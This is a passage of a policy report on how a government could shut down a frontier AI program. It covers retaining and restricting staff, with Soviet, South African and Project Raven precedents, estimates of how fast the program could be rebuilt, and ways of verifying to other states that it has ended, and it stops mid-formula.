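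Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions. That seems a sensible reading of the evidence. Over a generation, a country could lose the ability to build advanced warheads, but it is unlikely to lose the ability to build a simple bomb if it still has the uranium.

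### How far the argument holds for AI

AI researchers have published far more of their methods than bomb designers ever did. Meta even released the logbook from training its OPT-175B model, when hardware faults forced staff to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Readers can learn from it what usually goes wrong in a large training run. Leading companies now publish less about their best models, so the newest methods are more likely to exist only in private code and in people's heads.

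AI skills are also easier to practise than nuclear weapons skills. Preparing a nuclear test takes months, but an AI engineer can train a small model in an afternoon, see what went wrong and try again. However, lessons from small models don't always hold for very large ones, and few people get to practise running a cluster of 100,000 chips, so that skill is the most at risk.

The argument also assumes that the people with the skill stop working. In the United States, nuclear weapons designers all worked for a few government laboratories, so the government could in principle have ended the profession. If one country cancels its AI program, developers elsewhere will keep training engineers whom that country could later hire. Uninventing frontier AI would require nearly every developer to stop for many years.

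AI systems weaken the argument further. They now write most of the code at leading laboratories and do a growing share of the research. A model that can diagnose a failed training run has some of the skill that used to leave with the staff, and anyone with the weights can copy it. If a government dismisses 500 engineers but keeps a model that can do much of their work, it keeps some of the team's expertise. A government that wants the knowledge to fade would also have to deal with the weights of its coding and research models.

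#### Movement between companies and countries

AI researchers change employers often. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that about 80% of Anthropic's recruits stayed for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. That summer, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Every researcher who moves takes some knowledge to a competitor, so a cancelled program's secrets may have spread before it shuts down.

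Movement between countries is slower. The think tank MacroPolo used papers from a leading AI conference to estimate that 42% of top researchers worked outside their home country in 2022, down from 55% in 2019. Over the same period, the share of these researchers working in China rose from 11% to 28%, while the share working in the US fell from 59% to 42%. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still there.

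A state may not need to recruit from abroad. In 2025 researchers at the Hoover Institution found that, of about 200 people who had worked on papers by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, more than half had never studied or worked outside China. Conference papers and author lists miss people who do secret or purely practical work, so these figures cover scientists better than the engineers who keep clusters running. They still suggest that scattering one program's staff would mostly help other developers and do little to make the knowledge scarce.

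### Paying Soviet weapons scientists to stay

The collapse of the Soviet Union is the largest case of a state becoming unable to pay its weapons experts. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001) cites estimates that the country had between 30,000 and 75,000 senior weapons scientists when it collapsed, plus thousands of junior staff. Many lost their jobs or took deep pay cuts. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

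In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to pay weapons scientists to do civilian research. A sister centre in Kyiv followed. A team of scientists would propose a project, such as a cancer drug or a way to make reactors safer. Their own government had to approve it and certify their weapons experience. If the project sought US money, American officials and scientists then checked its merit and looked for military uses. They turned down a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because it could also have launched several warheads. They also recommended rejecting any project in which fewer than half of the scientists were former senior weapons scientists.

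The centre paid the scientists directly, so their institutes couldn't keep the money. A senior scientist earned $20 to $22 a day tax-free, when the average Russian worker earned about $4. At that rate, keeping a weapons designer busy for 95 days a year would have cost only about $2,000 in pay.

The National Research Council's *International Science and Technology Center* (2013) reports that the ISTC had spent more than $860 million since 1994 on about 2,760 projects with about 74,000 participants, or roughly $11,600 per participant. Russia later withdrew. A former director quoted in The Astana Times' *ISTC to be Headquartered at Nazarbayev University in 2015* believed Russian officials considered the work there finished. The centre moved to Kazakhstan. In *Kazakhstan* (2025), its current director, Angelieva, puts the total at 85,000 scientists and about $1.5 billion.

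These totals overstate how thorough the program was. In 2000, US-funded projects at the two centres employed about 6,500 senior weapons scientists, or 9% to 22% of the estimated total. Three-quarters of them spent four and a half months or less on the projects that year. GAO found that auditors had no right to check what the scientists did the rest of the time. Four biological weapons institutes under Russia's defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the program missed some of the people who worried Western governments most.

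A US Department of Energy program meant to find new work for people who had worked on Soviet weapons had trouble reaching them. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2008) examined 97 of its projects and found that 54% of the 6,453 participants claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. At least 972 were born in 1970 or later, too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. Officials at ten institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so the program was partly helping weapons institutes renew their workforce.

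#### What the scientists said they would do

Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed more than 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a 2004 lecture by Ball, reports that 21% would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea for work. The share was 12% among scientists who had received a Western grant and 25% among the others. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), their article on the survey, Ball and Gerber judge the Western assistance programs a success overall.

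The gap between the two groups is probably real. Half of the respondents had received grants, so each group had about 300 people, and the usual 95% margin of error for the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 300 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 300) ≈ 0.06

The true difference would then lie between about 7 and 19 percentage points. The actual range is somewhat wider because colleagues at the same institute tend to think alike and the survey covered only 20 institutes.

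It is much less certain that the grants caused the difference. Reviewers picked the better proposals, and a scientist with a strong project and foreign contacts had less reason to consider North Korea even without a grant. A fairer test would compare successful applicants with rejected ones, but only 12% of respondents, about 70 people, had applied and failed. The State Department's ISTC program also funded the survey, which was meant to evaluate that program's results. Respondents who knew this may have given answers to please the sponsor.

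The survey also left out the scientists who mattered most for nuclear weapons, because Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. Respondents who had done weapons-related research were as willing to move as the others, but we can infer little from this about warhead designers in closed cities.

Surveys of intentions are useful for comparing groups and deciding where to spend money, but they can't predict how many people will leave. A willing scientist also needs an offer and a way to leave, and a reluctant one may accept a large enough offer. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes Igor Domaradskij, a former biological weapons scientist who was desperate for work and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992. He reportedly got no response. If 21% of even 30,000 senior scientists had been willing to go, that would have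 been 6,300 people, but there are few documented cases of help to such states, though nobody has a full count.

One scientist sharing weapons skills could be enough to do damage. Dennis writes that Iran appears to have brought in Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist, to teach its engineers about fast-acting detonators. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) reports that Danilenko denies both helping Iran's nuclear program and working on nuclear weapons during his three decades at a leading Soviet weapons institute. Scientists could also pass on skills without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe growing concern about foreign students learning weapons technology inside Russia, which closed a course for Iranians at a technical university in St Petersburg in 1998.

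### South Africa's staff and the Khan network

When South Africa closed its nuclear weapons program, it treated the staff much like other redundant arms workers. The University of Pretoria's *Proliferation Risk Assessment of Former Nuclear Explosives/Weapons Program Personnel* (2007) draws on answers from 117 of the roughly 400 people who worked directly on the bombs over the years. Those who lost their jobs before April 1992 received one week's pay for each year of service, and those who left near the end received two. For the average seven and a half years of service, this came to about 7 or 14 weeks' pay. People who became unemployed typically took six months to find work, so most ran out of severance pay before then.

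Among the staff who lost their jobs, 71% were very dissatisfied, compared with 8% of those who moved to another state post. In March 1994 a group of 16 threatened to sell secrets to the highest bidder unless they received better packages, worth over $1 million in total. Armscor, the state arms company, went to court, and the group dropped its threat. Some later said in private interviews that they had been bluffing. Even so, paying them about $63,000 each would have been a cheap way to avoid the scare.

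The government was also careless about secrecy. Only 67% of respondents remembered a debriefing, and they disagreed about what they had to keep secret. One said, "I talk freely but nobody is very interested." Only four had received foreign offers of nuclear or arms work. However, the researchers had an overseas address for only one person, so they may have missed people who had left for good.

The best-known South African suppliers to a foreign nuclear program were outside the group that the university surveyed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, an associate of A. Q. Khan asked Gerhard Wisser at a dinner in Dubai in late 1999 to find somebody who could build a system of pipes. Wisser's engineering firm had imported equipment for South Africa's nuclear program in the 1980s. He brought in Johan Meyer, who had worked in the country's uranium enrichment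 program and by then owned a factory near Johannesburg. Wisser's commission was $1 million, about the same as the total the 16 bomb workers had wanted.

Meyer built a two-storey system to feed uranium gas through 1,000 centrifuges in Libya. The drawings from Pakistan were so poor that Wisser lent him an experienced colleague, Daniel Geiges, to improve them and help supervise the work. This fits Mackenzie and Spinardi's argument, since Khan's network had the designs but needed engineers who could make them work. Police found the finished system in September 2004, packed in 11 containers. Meyer admitted knowing that it was for a nuclear plant but said he hadn't known where. He gave evidence in exchange for having his charges dismissed. Wisser and Geiges said they had thought the system was for purifying water.

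Wisser pleaded guilty in 2007. According to the South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2007), he had also helped make and export pressure vessels for Pakistan's nuclear weapons program in 1994 and 1995, soon after South Africa's bomb factory closed. All his prison terms were suspended, but he had to spend three years under correctional supervision and give up €2.8 million and 6 million rand.

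In an AI program, people in a similar position would include the contractors who design cooling systems, connect the chips or run the cloud accounts. They may never see the weights, and officials may forget to debrief them. A staff list limited to the research team would have left out Meyer and Wisser.

South Africa also tried re-employing an expert it distrusted. Wouter Basson had run its secret chemical and biological program. Mail & Guardian's *Basson* (2012) reports his testimony that President Mandela took him back into the armed forces in 1995 because the US and British governments saw him as a threat. Office of the President's *Re-employment of Dr Wouter Basson* (1997) cites the need to control the program's information and expertise. The job gave the government some contact with him but little control, since he had kept trunks of program documents, which police found after his arrest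 in 1997.

### Choosing among the tools

Governments can combine several tools, and most work better on people who are content to cooperate.

| Tool | Where it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retention pay | Keeps staff through the shutdown | Companies can outbid the government |
| Civilian posts | Gives people useful work at home | May keep the team ready to restart |
| Secrecy duties | Protects specific results, often for life | Can't cover general skill; quiet breaches are hard to detect |
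| Limits on foreign employment | Stops open recruitment by foreign states | Misses private rivals and secret help |
| Notice periods | Gives recent results time to go stale | Expensive, and skill remains |
| Research restrictions | Applies whoever the employer is | Hard to define, and a severe limit on ordinary science |

Retention pay is most useful while the program is closing, because officials need the engineers who know where the checkpoints are, and inspectors may want to interview them later. After that, pay will be less effective than it was in Russia, where the ISTC could offer five times the average wage for $20 a day. Five times the average American wage would be roughly $350,000 a year, which a leading AI researcher could easily turn down.

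Civilian posts may appeal to researchers who care about the work itself, such as building models for medicine or testing other developers' systems for safety. In South Africa, transferred staff were far happier than those who lost their jobs. But if the whole team moves to one civilian institute, its members can restart the old program as soon as a new government asks. Officials who want the cancellation to last should spread the team across several institutes, even though this makes the civilian work harder.

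A secrecy duty should define exactly what it covers. A ban on telling anyone how the model was trained is so broad that engineers would break it in any technical job. A short list of protected results, such as a particular training method or the findings of a weapons test, is easier to obey and enforce. US courts have upheld lifelong secrecy agreements for intelligence staff, but an employer can't reasonably ask people to forget their general skills.

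Notice periods are meant to keep departing staff away from competitors until the AI methods they know are out of date. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year, with pay. California, where many leading American developers are based, makes most agreements of this kind unenforceable. Others can discover many of the same methods within a year, but a dangerous test result is no safer to share after that time.

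Restrictions on research go furthest, and the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban some AI research as well as large training runs. If only one country had such a ban, its researchers could move abroad and continue their work. An international ban would prevent this, but governments would have to decide which mathematics and engineering counted as dangerous, and then monitor people doing work that needs little more than a laptop.

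#### Project Raven

Project Raven, a hacking unit in Abu Dhabi, shows what can happen when a government relies mainly on secrecy duties. Reuters reported in 2019 that more than a dozen former US intelligence staff had worked for the unit, which spied on militants, rival governments, journalists and human rights activists for the United Arab Emirates and later targeted Americans. Several of the staff had learned their methods at the National Security Agency and went abroad for higher pay.

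US law had no general ban on taking such a job. In 2021 three former members of the unit agreed to pay almost $1.7 million between them to avoid prosecution for breaking export and computer crime laws. They had provided a military service to a foreign government without a licence. They also gave up any future US security clearance. By then the UAE had benefited from years of their work.

In March 2022 the US Congress restricted the work that people in certain sensitive intelligence posts, including contractors, can do after they leave, and it tightened the law that December. For 30 months, they may not do national security or intelligence work for a foreign government or a company it controls. The ban is permanent for China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria. Former staff must report such work for five years. Officials can grant exceptions, and a deliberate breach can bring up to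 five years in prison.

The law would have stopped somebody from going straight from the National Security Agency to Project Raven. But because the UAE isn't on the permanent list, the same person could take the job after 30 months if the work had an export licence. There seems to be no public evidence of how many people the law has deterred. It probably works best on respectable recruiters and people who want to return to government work, since both have something to lose. Somebody like Wisser, who had already helped his customers evade sanctions, would be harder to deter.

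A copy of this law for AI would not cover the most likely job changes. An engineer from a cancelled program could join a private developer in the same city the next week, with no foreign government involved. That may be fine if the program closed to save money, but if it closed because the model was dangerous, the government would need a restriction that also covered domestic companies, at least for work based on the dangerous results.

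#### The cost of holding people back

Restrictions can drive away the people a country most wants to keep. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, but in 1950 the US government accused him of communist sympathies and revoked his security clearance. It then prevented him from leaving for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. By the time it let him go to China in 1955, he no longer wanted to stay in the United States, and he was still able to lead the development of China's missiles.

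Many AI researchers in the United States come from other countries, so they have the option of leaving. Researchers who expect to be barred from future jobs may refuse to join a national program, or leave at the first rumour of cancellation. Limits on future jobs therefore need to be in the original contract, where people can weigh them against the pay. Imposing them on the last day would be unfair, and would encourage staff to leave before officials had finished the inventory.

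The scientists may accept reasonable limits, since most of those in Ball and Gerber's survey favoured some control over weapons researchers working abroad. For an AI program, it seems best to restrict only the people who know how to reproduce a dangerous capability, and to pay them for the time they lose. Paying 50 people $1 million a year for two years would cost $100 million, about 3% of the price of 100,000 new H100s. The other staff could leave with a written list of what they must keep secret, a reference that explains the gap in their CV, and enough severance pay to last until they find work.

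## How quickly the program could be rebuilt

A government that closes an AI program pays for guards, severance and lost hardware, and it needs a way to judge what the closure achieved. The most useful measure is rebuild time, the time from a decision to restart until the program regains its former capability. If a later government could undo the closure in five months, the closure achieved a five-month delay, regardless of how many disks were destroyed.

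Regaining the old capability is easier than catching up with the leading developers, who will have advanced since the program closed. If the program closed because its model was dangerous, regaining that capability is still the right test of whether it has been rebuilt.

### How long a training run takes

If the program deleted its weights but kept everything else, its engineers have to train the model again. The time this takes is:

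T = C / (N × p × u)

C is the number of operations in the training run, N is the number of chips, and p is each chip's peak speed in operations per second. The utilisation, u, is the share of that peak speed the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

For a run of 10^27 operations on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation:

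T = 10^27 / (100,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

These inputs are illustrative. The speed is roughly that of an H100 working on low-precision numbers. The run is about twice as large as that of Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, based on a speculative estimate in Epoch AI's data. The same run would take almost 2,500 years on 16 such chips, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites.

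The result also depends on the team. If less experienced engineers reached only 30% utilisation, the run would take 193 days. They would probably also need more experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI developers spend most of their computing on experiments. The original team could skip most of these because it already knows what worked. If a new team needed twice as much computing for experiments as for the final run, it would occupy the cluster for about 14 months in total.

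### Four starting points

The table assumes that the restart begins soon after the closure, that money is available, and that no copy of the weights survived unless the first column lists one. The last row is mostly judgement.

| What the program still has | Slowest step | Rough rebuild time |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, cluster and staff | Switching the systems back on and testing them | Days to weeks |
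| Cluster and staff | The training run | About 5 months |
| Staff | Building a new cluster | About 9 to 17 months |
| Neither cluster nor staff | Assembling a team and relearning the methods | Perhaps 1 to 3 years |

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives about four months as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, and 12 months as the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site. Adding the 145-day run brings the totals to roughly 9 and 17 months. A gigawatt would power more than six times as many chips as the example needs, so the shorter estimate fits the example better. Both estimates assume construction as fast as the fastest built or planned project, and a state that had to wait for a grid connection or a delivery of chips would need longer.

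A rich government might avoid construction by renting chips. If a cloud company had 100,000 suitable chips available and was willing to lease them, getting rid of the old cluster would delay the restart only by the time needed to sign a contract and move the data. Selling the old chips delays a restart much longer during a chip shortage, or under an agreement that stops cloud companies from leasing to a government that is restarting its program.

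Engineers can prepare the training data and managers can recruit during construction, so dispersing the old staff delays the rebuild only if assembling a capable team takes longer than construction. If construction takes 12 months and assembling the team takes 18, dispersal adds six months.

Relearning is harder to do in parallel with construction. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research that found the largest past advances in AI algorithms needed a lot of computing to develop and validate, and couldn't simply be scaled up from small versions. A new team without a cluster could practise on small models, but it might not discover what it had misunderstood until the full cluster was running.

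Precedents suggest that a new team could rebuild the program quickly, which is a concern if the government wants the closure to last. Epoch AI reports that a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers also released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. In both cases, the imitators knew that the method worked, which saved them from exploring dead ends. A government restarting its own program would also know which methods had worked, and it would probably have some of the old records.

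### Relearning how to make Fogbank

The United States' effort to make Fogbank again is a well-documented case of a state relearning a process it had abandoned. Fogbank is a secret material in some US nuclear warheads, including the submarine-launched W76. The United States stopped making it by the early 1990s and later dismantled the plant, keeping only a pilot plant that could make small test quantities.

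In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) started a program to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. By then, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the agency had kept few records of the process.

NNSA recognised the risk. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, which would leave two years to perfect the process. Until then, it would practise in the pilot plant. It also considered an easier substitute, but abandoned the idea because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. But the new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA temporarily moved the pilot plant's funding to other work. In March 2007 it discovered problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September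 2008.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays an explanation from a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, but their product was purer than the original. The warhead needed the impurity, so they had to revise the process to put it back. They evidently couldn't tell from the records that the impurity mattered.

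GAO puts the cost of the production problems at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on stand-by.

Specialists disagree about how much of this to blame on lost knowledge. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied forgetting the recipe. It said such problems are normal when building a complex production line from scratch, although the retirements had made the job harder. The Center reads GAO's findings as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise. GAO observes that the plant's delay in starting almost exactly matched the program's one-year delay.

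Both explanations are probably right. An experienced team might have known about the impurity from the start, and a team with the full two years might have discovered it before the deadline. Fogbank is good evidence that a restart from written records can fail in ways nobody predicts. But NNSA recovered the process, and the extra delay was one year in a restart that took about eight.

An AI team could make a similar mistake. Engineers who retrained a model from old notes might clean the data more thoroughly than their predecessors and unknowingly remove the material that gave the model one of its abilities. But they could test the model every few days during training, so they would probably notice the problem sooner than NNSA did.

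### Waiting for the cost to fall

A government that restarts its program years later has less work to do, because better algorithms and cheaper computing reduce the cost of reaching the old capability. Call the original cost K. If algorithms cut the computing required by a factor of a each year, and each dollar buys h times as much computing as the year before, the cost after t years is K / (a × h)^t. The time until a smaller budget, B, is enough is therefore:

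t = ln(K/B) / ln(a × h)

Suppose the original run cost $1 billion, a later group has $10 million, and h is 1.4. The two ends of the published range that Barnett reports for a, 3 and 60, give very different waits:

- At a = 3, the wait is ln(100) / ln(4.2), or about 3.2 years.
- At a = 60, it is ln(100) / ln(84), or about 1.0 year.
- If algorithms stop improving, a = 1 and the wait is ln(100) / ln(1.4), or about 13.7 years.

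The budgets and the value of h are also illustrative. If computing per dollar improved by 30% a year instead of 40%, the last wait would rise to 17.6 years, but the first to only 3.4 years.

The budget has a limited effect on the wait, because the wait depends on the budget's logarithm. A group with $1 million would wait only 50% longer than a group with $10 million, or 4.8 years at the slow rate. Keeping a capability away from poorly funded groups for a decade would therefore require much slower progress in algorithms.

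As the computing required falls, the slowest step also changes. At a = 3, reaching the old capability after three years takes 1/27 of the original computing. The old cluster could do that in less than six days, or about 3,700 chips could do it in 145 days. A government could house 3,700 chips in an existing data centre or rent them without attracting much attention. Construction then adds little delay, and the main obstacle is finding people who can do the work.

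### How fast algorithms improve

Barnett's range is wide partly because the estimates measure different things. The low end comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. The high end comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. That paper is from Barnett's own institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI.

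For each of several levels of capability, MIRI's analysis finds the models that reached it with less computing than any before them, and fits a line through them to see how quickly the requirement fell. Averaging the results with subjective weights gives 60, while the median is 16, so the top of the range depends heavily on how one combines the results. MIRI's own forecast for the following year was only 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

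Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 and an 80% range of 2 to 50, but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often don't disclose how much computing power they used, and the tests soon become too easy to be useful for tracking progress over many years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, gives a range of 2 to 6.

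The newest estimate is lower than Epoch AI's guess. In October, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates to get about 2.5, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The pooled figure fits this calculation imperfectly because the estimate most relevant to Tadepalli's question concerns the computing needed to run a model, not to train it. The table applies the same formula to each estimate, again with h = 1.4.

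| Source | Yearly gain, a | Wait until $10 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | 3.7 years (2.0 to 6.2) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 | 2.2 to 4.5 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2 to 50) | 1.7 years (1.1 to 4.5) |
| MIRI | 20 (2 to 200) | 1.4 years (0.8 to 4.5) |

A planner could reasonably assume a wait of one to five years. That range is narrow enough to rule out relying on cost alone for a decade, but too wide to set the date of a review.

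The formula may be too optimistic for a group with little money, because it assumes that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates for 2017 to 2023, and that both help more in larger runs. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which most language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. A $10 million run would benefit less from such changes than a $1 billion run. Epoch AI cautions that the 88% figure relies on extrapolating from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger.

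If the finding holds, limits on chips would also slow progress in algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if developers stopped increasing their computing power, capabilities that depend on large-scale algorithms would eventually stagnate. Researchers might then work on improving small runs, which would help a group with a small budget.

AI systems that do research could instead speed up progress. Tadepalli simulated whether they could keep accelerating AI progress without more chips or human researchers, and they did in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that the data are too noisy to treat this figure as a probability. But if such an acceleration began, past rates would be a poor guide and the waits in the table would be too long.

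### Shortcuts

#### A surviving checkpoint

A checkpoint saved 80% of the way through the example run would cut the training time from 145 days to 29. A copy of the finished weights, whether hidden or in custody, would make retraining unnecessary. The rebuild times for a deleted model therefore hold only if every checkpoint and copy of the weights was deleted.

#### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Epoch AI notes that developers can distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with around 4 billion tokens (words and word fragments). At about four characters per token, that is some 16 gigabytes of text, which fits on a phone.

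The results of distillation depend on the size of the student model. On AIME, a mathematics competition test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI weakly guesses that, across a broad set of abilities, distillation reduces the computing needed several-fold, but less than tenfold. A fourfold reduction would shorten the example run to about 36 days.

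Distilled models may do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere. Strong reasoning typically also requires training in which the model learns from its own trial and error, so the program would need to build systems for that. A company can refuse to sell access to its best model, but it can't easily tell an ordinary customer from a government collecting training data.

The program's own archive of outputs might be an easier source. If it holds several billion tokens of the model's answers, officials should consider how much it would shorten the rebuild before deciding to keep it.

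#### Open-weight models

The easiest shortcut is to download another developer's open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the best closed models' scores. At the start of December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo was 177. On Epoch AI's broader capability index, the gap has averaged four months since January.

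The gap is wider for some dangerous abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Such gaps can close quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key tests, though these tests may not have measured the cyber capabilities Amodei meant. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up.

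If these gaps persist, a government that deleted a frontier model today could probably download a rough equivalent three to seven months later. Retraining would take about as long, but the download would cost almost nothing. If the program was already six months behind the leading companies when it closed, a comparable open-weight model may have existed before deletion began.

Starting from a downloaded open-weight model is a poor shortcut when the cancelled model's value came from secret data, such as weapons tests or intelligence reports, because no public model has been trained on that data. A government would have to train the downloaded model further on its own copy, so deleting or locking up the data would lengthen the rebuild. Developers could also stop releasing open-weight models. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has leaned towards closed releases and that Meta has changed its position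 on open releases more than once.

### When other developers continue

Deleting a model delays a capability only until somebody else develops it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Finke assumes a similar American lead of about seven months.

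When one state cancels its program, other developers carry on largely as before, and their work also shortens the time that state would need to rebuild. Their research makes algorithms more efficient, their orders fund better chips, and some publish weights or sell access to models that a restarted program could distil.

If every major developer stopped, the same deletion would delay rebuilding for much longer. In the earlier example, the wait until a $10 million budget is enough rises from 3.2 years to 13.7 if algorithms stop improving but hardware doesn't. If hardware stops improving too, a × h equals 1 and that budget is never enough. Real restrictions wouldn't stop all progress, so the true wait would be shorter. Still, deleting a frontier model would probably delay rebuilding by months if a state acts alone, and could delay it by years under an agreement that the other leading developers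 also obey.

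## Convincing other states that the program has ended

A government that deletes its weights, sells its chips and releases its staff may still not convince any other state that the program is over. Rivals want to know whether the government's declaration of assets is correct and complete, which is also what IAEA inspectors check for nuclear material.

Inspectors can confirm that a country's declared material is in peaceful use without being able to confirm that its declarations are complete. In a statement for 2006 that the Acronym Institute reproduces, the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran's declared nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use, but the agency made no progress on its questions about whether Iran's declarations were complete.

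Completeness is harder to check. A state can easily prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but it can't demonstrate that it lacks one, as Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from a group at Oxford University. According to an IAEA account, the agency had only a limited ability to check completeness until the early 1990s, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program forced it to develop better ways of finding undeclared work.

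One such method is to account for something scarce. The IAEA did this with South Africa's uranium, and Harack and colleagues suggest doing it with computing power. Suppose a state bought 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for 98,500. The missing 1,500 would take about 26 years to repeat a training run that took the full cluster 145 days, so the inspectors can almost rule out a secret repeat, unless the state also bought chips they don't know about. But the missing chips could run 187 copies of an existing model, at eight chips per copy.

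### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear physicists have worked out how to check an owner's declaration about an object when the owner won't let anyone look inside it. Radiation measurements of a warhead can reveal its design, so a state that invites inspectors to watch dismantlement can't let them take ordinary readings.

Inspectors can instead compare each later item with a template, the radiation signature of a reference warhead they trust, such as one they picked at random from a deployed missile. To protect the design, the detector sits behind an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement but shows only a green light for a match or a red one for a mismatch.

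Both sides then have to trust the device. The host worries that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that information barriers make inspection systems more complex and harder to certify. They propose a zero-knowledge method instead, in which the inspector learns only whether the claim is true.

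A neutron source shines through the item onto an array of detectors that count the neutrons getting through. Before the test, out of the inspector's sight, the host loads each detector with the "negative" of the reference warhead, the count that would bring the total up to a fixed maximum, M. If the reference warhead lets r neutrons reach a detector and the test item lets through t, the detector ends with:

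final count = (M − r) + t

If the two items match, every detector shows about M, and the inspector learns nothing about r. *ZKPs* (2020) compares this to laying a photograph over its own negative, which gives a flat grey image. In simulations that Glaser (2015) presented, M was 5,000. If the reference lets 1,200 neutrons reach one detector, the host loads that detector with 3,800, and a genuine item brings the count to about 5,000. If somebody has removed metal from the item and 1,900 get through, the count is 5,700, far outside the normal random variation of about 70.

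A dishonest host could load an array with the negative of a fake instead. To prevent this, the host prepares two arrays, and the inspector chooses at random which to put behind the real reference warhead and which behind the test item. An array matched to the fake then has a 50% chance of ending up behind the real warhead and exposing the fraud. Over n rounds, the chance of catching the host is 1 − (1/2)^n, which is 50% after one round and over 95% after five.

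*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) reports calculations in which the protocol detected missing material without revealing any information. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a working version that researchers built and tested on metal cubes. No arms control treaty is known to use the protocol yet.

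### Why the method can't find hidden weights

Inspectors could check declared weights in a similar way, by comparing the hash of the file about to be deleted with the checkpoint hashes that Cankaya proposes collecting during training. This would stop a government from deleting a dummy file and keeping the real model.

It would still not show whether other copies exist, because they would have the same hash. Harack and colleagues think it is extremely difficult for a state to credibly show that nobody has copied its data.

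Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the government hid a copy. The declared file passes the test whether or not a hidden copy exists, so the rival should still think 30% afterwards. Only a check that might have exposed the hidden copy can change that estimate. If p is the rival's estimate and d is the chance that the check would expose an existing copy, then a check that finds nothing lowers the estimate to:

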